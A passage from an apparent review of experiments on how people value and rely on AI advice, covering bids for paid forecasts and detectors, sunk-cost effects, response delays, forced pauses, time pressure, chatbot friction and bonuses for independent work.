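Hanaki and colleagues tested 311 students at the University of Osaka. Each student looked at a graph of an unnamed company's share price over 12 months and forecast the price 30 days after the graph ended. After ten graphs, the student bid between 0 and 10 points for advice and then forecast all ten again. The computer drew a new price for the advice on each graph, so the same bid could buy advice on some graphs and not others. The student then saw the results and repeated the exercise with ten new graphs and a new bid.

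The advice was a forecast for the same graph. One group could buy a machine-learning algorithm's forecast, the second the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, and the third the average forecast of 233 students. Nobody learned beforehand how accurate the forecasts were.

An exact forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error took off one point, down to zero. Advice bought for 5 points therefore had to cut the error by 5 percentage points, for example from 8% to 3%, to break even. A student whose own forecast was off by less than 5 percentage points would have lost points by buying even perfect advice at that price.

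The results for the first set of bids were as follows:

| | Algorithm | Analysts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid | 4.97 | 4.21 | 3.02 |
| Points gained on graphs with advice | 0.07 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Change after paying for the advice | −3.08 | −2.17 | −1.43 |
| Weight of advice | About 0.8 | About 0.8 | 0.57 |

People bid most for the algorithm's forecasts, which helped them least, though the gap between those bids and the bids for the analysts' forecasts could be due to chance (p = 0.095). They bid clearly less for the students' forecasts than for either of the others. People who could buy the algorithm's forecasts improved slightly more on the graphs where they didn't get one than on those where they did, by 0.5 points. The researchers calculate that to avoid losing out on average, people could have bid no more than 1.9 points for the analysts' forecasts, 1.1 for the students'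 and nothing for the algorithm's.

The average bid of 4.97 on a scale from 0 to 10 is about what we would expect if people chose at random, so confusion may have inflated the bids. But confusion can't easily explain why people bid almost 2 points less for the students' advice under the same rules. People may also have bid out of curiosity, or because the 10 points they received per graph to spend on advice felt like free money. A point was worth 6 yen, so people lost an average of about 18 yen, or roughly 12 US cents, on each purchase from the algorithm.

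People therefore relied too much on the algorithm when they bought its forecasts, judged by the points they earned. They also followed the forecasts closely once they had them. (The weights in the table exclude the cases, about a tenth of the total, in which people moved away from the advice or beyond it.) Bids measured how much people wanted to see the advice, but within each group, people who bid more did not follow it more closely.

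### Overpayment despite feedback

After the first experiment, Hanaki and colleagues suspected that their detailed descriptions of the algorithm and the analysts had impressed people too much. They also thought the feedback was too sparse and that people with low bids had seen too little of the advice to judge it. In February 2026 they ran a second experiment with 201 people to address these problems.

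Participants now made a new bid for each of 20 graphs. After every graph they saw the advice, whether or not they had bought it, along with its error, the points it would have earned and their own gain or loss after paying. They earned the 10 points they could spend on advice by moving sliders on a screen, so that the points would feel less like a gift. Half read a detailed description of the algorithm or the analysts, and the other half saw only a brief label.

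The descriptions made no significant difference. In the first round, people who read a description bid an average of 3.03 points for the algorithm and 3.75 for the analysts, both lower than in the first experiment. Bids then fell by about 0.04 points a round for the algorithm and 0.03 for the analysts, a total of less than one point over the experiment.

In the first ten rounds, advice from both sources improved people's forecasts, but the improvement was worth less than the advice cost. In the last ten, the improvement from the algorithm was no longer distinguishable from zero, and buyers' losses grew. The researchers point out that people's own first forecasts had improved by then, from about 12.5 points to 14.5, which left less room for advice to help.

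Some of that improvement probably came from easier graphs. Based on the share prices the researchers published, someone who always repeated the last price on the graph would have averaged 14.2 points in the first ten rounds and 15.2 in the last ten. Easier graphs could therefore account for about half of the two-point improvement.

The same calculation shows that the advice was a poor purchase. Repeating the last price costs nothing and would have beaten people's average first forecast in both halves of the experiment. An economist who believes that share prices already reflect all available information would do roughly the same. Hanaki and colleagues note that anyone who holds this view should bid nothing for advice from any source.

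Participants based their bids mostly on how accurate the advice had been. If the algorithm's advice had improved their past forecasts by an extra point on average, they bid about 0.16 points more for it. Feedback about their gains after subtracting what they paid had no such effect. People seem to have considered whether the advice worked, but not whether it had worked well enough to cover its price. They also bid 0.3 to 0.4 points less for each extra step of confidence in their own forecast, on a five-step scale. This adjustment was in the right direction, as when people with poor memories chose more reminders, but the bids were still too high overall.

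People bid similar amounts for the algorithm's and the analysts' forecasts, but they gave the algorithm's a weight of about 0.6 and the analysts' a weight between 0.7 and 0.8. This time, people who bid more for the algorithm's forecasts followed them more closely, and each extra point bid was associated with a weight 0.03 to 0.06 higher. Bids for the analysts' forecasts showed no such link.

### A ChatGPT detector or a human partner

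Stock prices are unusually hard to predict, so people might value AI advice more accurately on a task they can inspect for themselves. In *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) gave 158 students in Japan news articles of about 400 characters and asked what percentage of each one AI had written. Some students read articles that GPT-2, an early language model, had written or extended, while others read articles from the much stronger GPT-4o.

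The students read each article for 30 seconds, gave an answer, and then had up to two minutes to read it again and revise. For this second reading, about half could buy a chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to estimate the percentage. The rest could buy a chat with another participant. Students bid up to 500 yen under a version of the BDM mechanism, once before the first 11 articles and again before the last 11. Their average bids, in yen, were as follows:

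| | GPT-2 articles, first bid | GPT-2 articles, second bid | GPT-4o articles, first bid | GPT-4o articles, second bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI detector | 202 | 213 | 207 | 244 |
| Another participant | 87 | 76 | 110 | 92 |

So people bid about twice as much for the AI as for a human partner, and sometimes almost three times as much. The payment rule shows how optimistic this was. The penalty for a wrong final answer grew with the square of the error, and an error of 30 percentage points cost

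0.8 × 0.3 × 30² = 216 yen.

First answers were off by 27 to 33 percentage points on average. For someone who expected a typical error, paying 207 yen was worthwhile only if the detector would remove nearly all of it.

The detector reduced people's errors no more than a partner did. On the GPT-2 articles, the average error fell by about 4 percentage points between the first and second answers, whether people had access to the detector or to a partner. On the GPT-4o articles, it hardly fell. These averages include the articles that people reread alone. People who had help removed less of their first error than those who spent the two minutes by themselves.

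As with the share prices, students would have done better on the harder task by following a free rule. Always answering 50% would have given an average error of 27.5 percentage points, while students with access to the detector were off by about 32 points on the GPT-4o articles, even after their second reading.

Fu and Hanaki estimate that people with the detector earned 226 to 280 yen less in rounds with help than in rounds without it, and that people with a human partner earned 112 to 145 yen less. These figures overstate the actual losses because the researchers subtracted each person's full bid, while buyers under the BDM mechanism pay only about half their bid on average. When the researchers subtracted the expected price instead, the comparisons between groups gave similar results.

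Besides overestimating the detector's accuracy, people may have bid more for it because they wanted to avoid discussing the article with a stranger. Such a discussion takes some social effort, and the stranger may not know the answer either, whereas pasting an article into a chatbot is easy. People who wanted to avoid the discussion would bid less for a partner even if they thought both kinds of help were equally accurate.

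The researchers expected people to bid more for help with the GPT-4o articles because these were harder to judge, but bids were not significantly higher. This was not necessarily a mistake by the bidders. In the theory, a harder task makes advice more valuable only if the person's accuracy falls by more than the adviser's. The detector also struggled with the harder articles, so bidding more would have meant paying more for equally poor help.

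Halfway through, students saw how much they had improved with help and without it. They were more likely to raise their bids afterwards if they had the detector rather than a partner, or if they had improved more with help. Fu and Hanaki describe this as rising demand for the detector, but average bids did not change significantly in any of the four groups, and a larger improvement with help did not lead to a larger increase in bids. It is safer to conclude that the feedback did not lower bids.

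### When people bid too little

People don't always pay too much for AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 US adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves, and received 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who expected it to keep succeeding at the same rate could calculate what each attempt was worth.

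| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | 50 cents × success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

As failures increased, bids fell by only 6 cents, while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. People bid less than the expected reward for all three versions of the tool, and the gap was widest for the most reliable one. Some of the gap is reasonable, because writing instructions takes effort, people could fail by writing them badly, and a cautious person will pay less for a gamble than its average reward. People may also have given ten examples less weight than their existing beliefs about AI.

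The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, since a tool that can't do simple things seems unpredictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Researchers can also use bids to separate the appeal of an AI label from the quality of the AI's output. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people and a separate AI each designed computer games by giving instructions to the same AI coding agent. Other participants tried each game and then bid to play it for at least another minute instead of a basic version. In the first of three studies, which involved 1,025 people altogether, they bid an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the people's games.

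Some of the bidders knew who had designed each game and others didn't. Across the studies, those who didn't know bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and those who did know bid 6.0 cents more. Knowing the designer made no detectable difference, so bidders apparently preferred the AI's games themselves, which they rated as more fun, creative and polished. They had already tried the games, whereas someone who bids for a forecast has to guess how good it will be. That may be why people in the Japanese experiments bid high for AI advice even though its quality didn't justify the bids.

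The amateur designers had expected their own games to beat the AI's by 9 cents, and the creative professionals had expected theirs to win by 17 cents. People this confident in their own work would probably bid too little for an AI's ideas, just as overconfident people in the theory's example turn down help that is worth its fee.

An older study shows that introducing a price can put people off even when they set it themselves. Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, had 449 people run an imaginary lemonade stand with advice on how many cups to make. Up to 94% took the advice when it was free. When the researchers announced that it would no longer be free and asked people what they would pay, 77% wanted it.

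Everyone in that experiment received the same kind of advice under different labels. People offered about 1.0 game coin, worth 2 cents, for advice from an algorithm with no explanation, and 1.8 coins if the advice came with a short phrase about the data behind it or its accuracy. Hanaki and colleagues' descriptions had no such effect. This may be because their participants saw a record of the advice's performance after every graph, but the descriptions made no difference to their first bids either.

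### Whether paying makes people follow advice more

People often let money they can't get back influence what they do next, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. According to the theory, someone who has paid for advice should treat it the same way as if it were free, but they may follow it to avoid feeling that they wasted the money. If so, a fee could reduce the number of requests and increase over-reliance on each answer.

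The best-known evidence for this is Gino (2008), *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* In the first study, 73 students estimated the dates of events in US history, such as the founding of NATO. They answered a set of 15 questions, then answered the same questions again with free advice if they wanted it. They did the same with a second set, but this time the advice cost $4. About half the students did the paid-advice set first. In both cases, the advice was a randomly chosen answer from someone no better informed.

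Almost everyone (95%) took the free advice, and 56% bought the paid advice. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.46 when it was free and 0.72 when they paid for it. Two equally well-informed people are usually most accurate when they average their answers, which means a weight of 0.5. By that standard, people gave free advice about the right weight and relied too much on advice they paid for.

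Buying the advice was also a bad deal. An answer within ten years of the true date earned 40 cents, so the advice had to turn ten of the 15 answers from wrong to right to recover the $4.

The evidence suggests that the 56% who bought advice would not have followed it as closely if it had been free. Gino reported that buyers had been no less confident in their first answers than non-buyers, and they gave free advice a weight of only about 0.4. A second study, with 88 people, removed the choice of whether to buy. Everyone received both kinds of advice and had to pay $4 for one of them. They gave free advice a weight of 0.42 and paid advice 0.62.

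It is hard to know how far to trust this evidence, although it looks strong. In 2025, Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers. Gino has denied wrongdoing, and those findings do not show that anything is wrong with the 2008 paper. But Gino was its only author, so no co-author can vouch for the data. The paper's entry in Many Co-Authors (*Living #136*), a project that records where the data in Gino's papers came from, contains no statement from Gino about the data or about whether to retract the paper.

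The paper's main test of the effect compares how the 41 buyers in the first study used paid and free advice. The test's reported degrees of freedom, which depend on how many people it includes, imply that it used only about ten of those buyers. The method may have dropped anyone with a missing value, and a value was missing whenever the advice matched a person's first answer.

Two earlier studies by other researchers had similar results. According to Gino's summary, Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004) found that people who committed money to an expert in advance used the expert's advice more when estimating the prices of backpacks, and made better estimates. Patt, Bowles and Cash (2006) found that paying in advance made expert advice more credible. But the advisers in both studies were experts, so people may have followed the advice because they thought it was good, not because they had paid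 for it.

A larger experiment suggests that a high price can have the opposite effect when it makes the adviser rich. In *Ignoring Good Advice*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) had 1,503 people guess coin tosses and answer questions from a visual IQ test. Higher scores improved their chance of a bonus. They could then replace their answers with another participant's, and the researchers explained exactly how this would change their expected payoff.

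About a quarter of the time, people kept their own answers even though their adviser's were better. When the researchers had given the adviser a $100 prize instead of 50 cents, people accepted good advice 5.5 percentage points less often. Their questionnaire answers suggest that envy was part of the reason.

This is evidence against the idea that people defer to advice simply because it looks expensive. It doesn't directly contradict the paid-advice effect, because the researchers paid the advisers and the recipients spent nothing. It also may not apply to AI, since few people are likely to envy a chatbot, though some may resent the company behind it.

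Ronayne and Sgroi also measured how prone people in the experiment were to the sunk-cost fallacy. They estimate that the most prone took good advice less often than the least prone, by 21 percentage points in the coin task and 16 in the IQ task. Having put effort into their own answers, these people seemed reluctant to give them up. Someone who works on a problem and then pays for advice could feel pulled toward both their own answer and the advice. The studies of history dates, share prices and news articles all asked for a first answer before giving advice, so they may underestimate how closely people follow a chatbot they consult straight away.

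### Telling payment apart from selection

Outside an experiment, people who pay for AI help will usually differ from people who don't. In the second share-price experiment, people bid more when they were less confident in their own forecasts. People with less confidence would probably rely on advice even if it were free.

Skill and reputation can also affect whether people pay for AI advice. In Erlei and Meub (2024), *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, participants played experts who diagnosed customers' problems and could rent an algorithm for 10 coins a round. When customers could keep track of individual experts, the more skilled experts rented it less often. The researchers suggest that these experts refused the algorithm to show they didn't need it. Comparing users who pay with those who don't in such a market would therefore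 partly mean comparing weaker experts with stronger ones.

The BDM mechanism allows a fairer test, which compares people who made the same bid but paid different prices. Among people who bid 6 points, for example, some would pay 1 and others 5, and all would know that the price was random and unrelated to the advice's quality. Including some prices of zero would extend the test to free advice.

Hanaki and colleagues collected the data for such a test, but their main analysis relates how closely people followed the advice to what they bid, not to what they paid. People who bid more for the algorithm followed it more closely in the second experiment, but they may simply have trusted it more to begin with. No published experiment on AI advice appears to have made the comparison between prices.

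Whether paying for advice makes people follow it more closely affects how much a fee can reduce the advice's influence. In Gino's first study, 95% of people took free advice and gave it a weight of 0.46, so averaged over everyone, answers moved about 44% of the way towards the advice. At $4, 56% took it and gave it a weight of 0.72, so the average movement was about 40%. If those figures are right, the fee cut the number of people taking advice by two-fifths but barely reduced its overall influence. Had buyers given the advice the same weight as people who got it free, the average movement would have fallen to 26%.

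## When the price is time: delays, pauses and misjudged speed

AI help takes time even when it is free, because people have to write a request, wait for the reply and read it. A company or school that wanted people to think twice before asking could lengthen the wait instead of charging a fee. Such delays are easy to confuse with deadlines and with forced pauses, which make people wait a few seconds after seeing the AI's advice before they can answer, but each affects a different part of the decision.

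### How time enters the decision

In the theory of paid help, the effort cost λ covers both the time and the mental strain of working alone. To study delays, it helps to separate the two and to count the time and strain of using the AI as well. Suppose each second is worth v points to a person. Working alone takes t_H seconds and using the AI takes t_A, while the mental strain of each is equivalent to losing m_H and m_A points. If the AI is free but its help arrives D seconds late, the advantage of asking is

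(P_AI − P_H) × (γ + β) + (m_H − m_A) + v × (t_H − t_A − D).

A delay before help therefore works like a fee of v × D points. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* fixed the price of time in its sliding-block experiment by charging players 1 cent a second, but most people have only a vague sense of what a second is worth to them. A delay matters less if they can do something useful while they wait, and they may even solve the problem before the help arrives.

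Checking advice normally takes time that people could save by accepting it at once. A forced pause after the advice makes them wait whatever they decide. During a 10-second pause, they can check for ten seconds without losing extra time, though checking still takes mental effort. The model therefore predicts that people will check more and accept wrong advice less often. It predicts fewer requests only if people know the pause is coming and take it into account before they ask.

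A deadline raises v, the value of each second, which favours the quicker option. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one earns nothing and each second is worth 0.05 points. Working alone takes 60 seconds and using the AI takes 20. The table leaves out mental strain and shows how accurate the AI must be, compared with the person, to be worth asking.

| Added delay | No deadline | Deadline that doubles the value of time |
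|---|---|---|
| None | At most 20 percentage points less accurate | At most 40 points less accurate |
| 30 seconds | At most 5 points less accurate | At most 10 points less accurate |
| 60 seconds | At least 10 points more accurate | At least 20 points more accurate |

The deadline makes people more willing to follow a less accurate AI when the delay is short, but less willing to ask when the delay is 60 seconds, because asking is then slower than working alone.

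### Waiting for the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of a delay in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In one version, people saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before a simulated AI's suggestion appeared. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in a third they answered first and could then revise. The researchers compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

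The three designs together reduced over-reliance by the accuracy standard, though people still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. Because that comparison groups the designs, it can't isolate the effect of the wait. The button required only a click, while the wait both delayed the help and gave people 30 seconds to study the meal before the AI could influence them.

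People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy thinking than to people who don't. In the model's terms, a wait gives everyone more time to think but doesn't make the thinking easier.

Chatbot users seem to tolerate waits well. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for three short tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving an email to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned each person a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every reply began to appear. The length of the wait had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent. People whose tasks called for new content averaged 6.2 prompts, and those whose tasks called for advice averaged 5.1.

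Participants received $4 for a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. At that rate, the extra time spent waiting 20 seconds instead of 2 was worth nearly 5 cents per prompt. However, the experiment could have missed a small drop in prompts. And because everyone was told to use the assistant, it can't show whether a long wait would have stopped some people from asking at all.

Many people didn't notice the wait. When Tan and colleagues asked afterwards, 27% of the 2-second group, 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group said they noticed a delay. Of the 140 people who did, about 45% said it made little or no difference. Twelve said they changed how they worked, for example by putting more into each prompt, and seven of these were in the 20-second group. The theory predicts this kind of bundling when each request has a flat fee.

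Longer waits also made the replies seem more thoughtful, although the same model wrote them all. Ratings on a seven-point scale rose from 5.76 after 2-second waits to 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. About 31% of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly, but a delay meant to discourage requests could still backfire by making the help look more valuable.

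### Pausing after the answer

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a forced pause on people answering 30 school science questions. Participants answered each question, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone. After learning the correct answer, participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

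In one group, anyone whose trust was above 8 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's next answer before making a final choice. The pause reduced over-reliance, measured by how often people switched to a wrong AI answer, and made their final answers more accurate. They had already answered the question themselves, so they could spend the time comparing the two answers, as the model predicts.

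Another group saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the AI's answer whenever their trust was below 5. The researchers hoped this would lead sceptical people to accept more correct advice, but it did not help. The message appeared only when trust was low and the pause only when trust was high, so the two results don't show that a pause after advice works better than a delay before it. A delay before the answer might still reduce over-reliance among people who trust the AI too much. The experiment had only 30 people in each group and covered one task.

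It makes sense to pause only the most trusting people, because pausing everyone would waste the time of those who are already careful. When Srinivasan and Thomason studied doctors making diagnoses, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But few systems ask users to rate their trust after every answer. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier answers, and none reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

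### Working against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules to the aliens' symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI's recommendations averaged 0.70. The researchers counted over-reliance whenever a person's answer matched a wrong or inferior recommendation from the AI.

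In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without on-screen timers. When advice appeared before they answered, they over-relied 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with timers kept hurrying after the timers disappeared, which made the comparison less clear. So in the second experiment, each of the 316 people saw timers either throughout or not at all.

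| | Average score, without → with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When advice came first, over-reliance rose clearly with the timers (p = 0.008), as the model predicts for an AI that saves time. Yet scores in this group hardly fell, while the scores of people without AI fell sharply, so the help became more valuable under time pressure even though people followed more of the bad advice. Dividing the scores by the times gives about 1.08 points a minute with advice first, 0.83 with advice after a first answer and 0.70 without AI. Someone trying to maximize points in a fixed time would therefore do best with advice first, even though that group over-relied most by the accuracy standard.

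The on-screen timers made people who saw advice first work almost twice as fast, as if their time were worth more, even though the timers didn't reduce the time they had. Everyone had 20 minutes, and there was no penalty for exceeding the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, although the numbers on the screen turned red.

People who rely on AI the most may benefit from having to answer before they see its advice. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves by how much they over-relied on AI. On hard puzzles with timers, the half who over-relied more were 70% accurate when they had to answer first and 55% accurate when they saw the advice first. The other half were about equally accurate either way, so answering first only slowed them down.

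The effect of time pressure also depends on when it applies. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw advice and could then revise. People did not consistently rely on the AI more when they had less time to study the problem, and they usually relied on it less when they had less time to revise. This fits the model, because the quickest option for someone who already has an answer is to keep it.

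Time pressure can affect experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but about 7% of the time a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct one. The time limit made the experts rely on the AI significantly more. It also made the errors from these reversals larger, though not more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

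### Adding friction to a chatbot

Designers can also make a chatbot slower to use without delaying its reply. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward ones, and alone. One chatbot showed its reply for only 15 seconds at a time. Another required a prompt of at least 20 words and limited its reply to about half the length of the prompt. Two others made people draft their own reply first or hold down four keys to read the chatbot's text. The last two gave people one sentence at a time or asked them questions instead of providing any text.

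Writing with the ordinary chatbot took an average of 3.15 minutes. The 20-word minimum added 3.41 minutes, and writing with any of the six awkward chatbots took longer on average than writing alone. Anyone who cared only about speed should have ignored them, but participants had been told to use them. Some still relied on them less, including one who said of the 15-second limit, "I just wrote it myself."

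People felt more ownership of their writing with all six awkward designs than with the ordinary chatbot, and they remembered more of their text with most of the six. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with the one that only asked questions and 0.88 when people wrote alone. These results suggest that people were more involved in the writing, but they don't show whether people used the chatbots' help more wisely, because the study didn't measure over-reliance.

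The extra effort didn't always go into the writing. One participant met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. When the chatbot gave only one sentence at a time, people sent an average of 6.0 prompts instead of 2.1. Chen and Gero also considered hiding each reply for a long time but rejected the idea because the wait seemed too long for such short exchanges and might feel like punishment.

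### Expecting AI to be faster

Time can influence a decision about using AI help only if people have a reasonable idea of how long each option takes. Yu and colleagues asked 401 people to predict how long 24 simple tasks would take alone and with help, and had another 836 do the tasks either alone or with GPT-4o. The tasks included naming an Olympic medallist, explaining how to boil an egg and summarising an article.

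People expected the chatbot to save 68.5 seconds per task, but completion times with and without it didn't differ overall. Their predictions for working with AI were too short by nearly a minute. Their predictions for working alone were accurate on average, although they underestimated the time for some kinds of task and overestimated it for others. They expected help from a highly intelligent person to save only 17 seconds.

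The chatbot saved people an average of 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no difference on the easier ones. The worst case was a logic problem that people expected to finish more than two minutes faster with the chatbot but that took them nearly two minutes longer, largely because the chatbot's explanations were long and hard to follow.

People spent little of this time waiting for the chatbot, which replied in 2.89 seconds on average. They spent most of the rest writing prompts and reading the replies. Current models are much better than GPT-4o and may give clearer answers, but people would still need time to describe the task.

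The chatbot made the work feel easier but saved no time overall. It significantly reduced effort on 15 of the 24 tasks, but significantly reduced time on only three. Copying the instructions straight into the chatbot reduced effort a little more but did not significantly reduce time. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. People who disliked thinking expected to save more time, while experience with AI made no difference to the accuracy of predictions.

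The researchers discarded wrong and careless answers, so these comparisons cover only acceptable work. They didn't control for motivation, and every task took less than five minutes. But a similar mistake can occur in longer work. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which early-2025 AI tools slowed programmers down by 19%, although they had expected to work faster.

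### Choosing help that saves no time

In three companion experiments, Yu and colleagues examined how these expectations relate to people's choices. In the first, 498 people could choose whether to use a chatbot. They used it on 38% of the easier tasks, although a separate group had predicted that they would use it on only 20%. For five of the tasks, almost nobody predicted using AI, yet between 21% and 54% of people used it.

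The second experiment again compared predicted and measured times, this time with 1,601 participants. Participants expected the chatbot to save an average of 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, a saving that could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, people took 70 seconds with the chatbot and 60 without it. They spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing prompts, more than the 43.3 seconds they had expected the whole task to take with AI.

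In the third experiment, using the chatbot didn't correct the mistake. People who had to use it for two tasks were afterwards less likely to agree that the next tasks were faster to do alone, and they used it more often. People who had done their first two tasks alone used the chatbot about as often as people who had done no tasks beforehand. When the researchers asked people to explain their choices, those who used the chatbot and those who didn't both said their way was faster.

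When the researchers assigned people to a method at random, those with AI reported less effort. When people could choose, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment). This may only be because people who already found a task difficult were more likely to ask for help.

These results roughly suggest how people would respond to an added delay. If only time mattered, a well-informed person would stop asking for help on the average task once the delay passed 7.5 seconds, while someone with typical expectations would keep asking until it passed 55.7 seconds. With a 20-second delay, the person with typical expectations would still ask, expecting to save about 36 seconds, but would actually lose 12.5.

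People will wait even longer if it saves them effort. If avoiding the extra effort of working alone is worth 30 seconds to someone, they should accept a delay of up to 37.5 seconds on the average task, even if they know exactly how long everything takes. Judged by overall benefit, using a chatbot that is 10 seconds slower on an easy task is over-reliance only if the effort saved is worth less than that time. The experiments didn't measure how much time people would give up to avoid the effort, so they can't show how many requests were mistakes.

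A delay also wastes the time of everyone who still asks, whereas a fee gives the money to someone else. Suppose a 20-second delay stops 10 out of every 100 requests, each of which would have wasted 10 seconds. The delay saves 100 seconds on those 10 requests but adds 1,800 seconds to the other 90, a net loss of about 28 minutes. To be worthwhile, it would have to bring another benefit, such as better decisions or more practice, worth more than that lost time.

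## Paying for independent work and raising the stakes

Instead of charging people who use AI, an employer can pay extra to people who do without it. People earn this bonus only when their own answer is right, so if P_H is their chance of being right alone, a bonus of θ points affects the choice exactly as much as a fee of

c = P_H × θ.

In the theory's example, a bonus of 2.5 points offset 2 points of effort for someone who was right 80% of the time. For someone who is right 40% of the time, the same bonus would offset only 1 point. The bonus therefore gives people who are likely to fail alone less reason to refuse help, which works better for an employer who wants correct answers than for a teacher who wants weaker students to practise.

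Employers pay for bonuses themselves unless they cut ordinary pay to fund them. In the reminder experiments, people used less help when they saw its price as a loss. Missing out on a bonus may feel like less of a loss than paying a fee, so the bonus may have to be larger than the fee to have the same effect.

A fee can also be easier to enforce than a reward for independent work. Players in the logic puzzles weren't shown where an object belonged until they paid. An employer who rewards independent work has to know whether the work was independent, which is difficult if the AI's answer is already on the screen.

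### A bonus for deciding alone

Holstein and colleagues tested such a bonus on 180 people in the United States, with 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. For each picture, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the picture themselves on a second screen without the AI's answer. The researchers picked ten pictures that people usually classified better than the AI, ten that the AI classified better, and ten on which the two were about equal.

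One group received no bonus, one received a flat bonus on every picture, and one received a targeted bonus only when the AI's confidence was below 50%. Correct answers paid as follows:

| | Accepted from the AI | Own answer |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence below 50% | 3p | 9p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence 50% or more | 3p | 3p |

Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80 from correct answers, so they in effect funded the bonuses themselves. People with the flat bonus earned no more for working alone than the group without a bonus, and 3p less for each correct answer they accepted from the AI. Financially, this amounted to a 3p fee for using the AI, charged only when its answer was correct.

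| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted AI's answer, people better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accepted AI's answer, about equal | 49% | 18% | 32% |
| Accepted AI's answer, AI better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accuracy, people better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy, AI better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

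Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer much less often. Over-reliance fell by the accuracy standard, since people accepted fewer answers on pictures they would usually have classified better themselves. But acceptance fell further on pictures where the AI was better. People without a bonus were already selective, accepting 73% of answers in the AI's strongest group of pictures and 22% in its weakest, a gap of 51 percentage points. The flat bonus cut that gap to 14 points, and the targeted bonus cut it to 39.

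The evidence that the bonuses changed accuracy is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly raised overall accuracy and the flat bonus significantly lowered it, each by only about one percentage point. They gave more weight to participants whose behaviour they could measure more precisely, and their test results are so extreme that the calculation seems to have counted those weights as thousands of extra people. With 60 people per group, effects of the reported size would have p-values of about 0.6, and even the rise from 49.9% to 57.3% would have a p-value of about 0.17. The overall fall in acceptance is large enough to remain significant after this correction. On the pictures that people classified better, only the targeted bonus clearly reduced acceptance.

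The targeted bonus also made the task feel more demanding, and people finished fewer pictures. Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures gives roughly 15.4 correct answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the flat bonus. An employer who pays for output would rank the three schemes differently from one who cares about the error rate.

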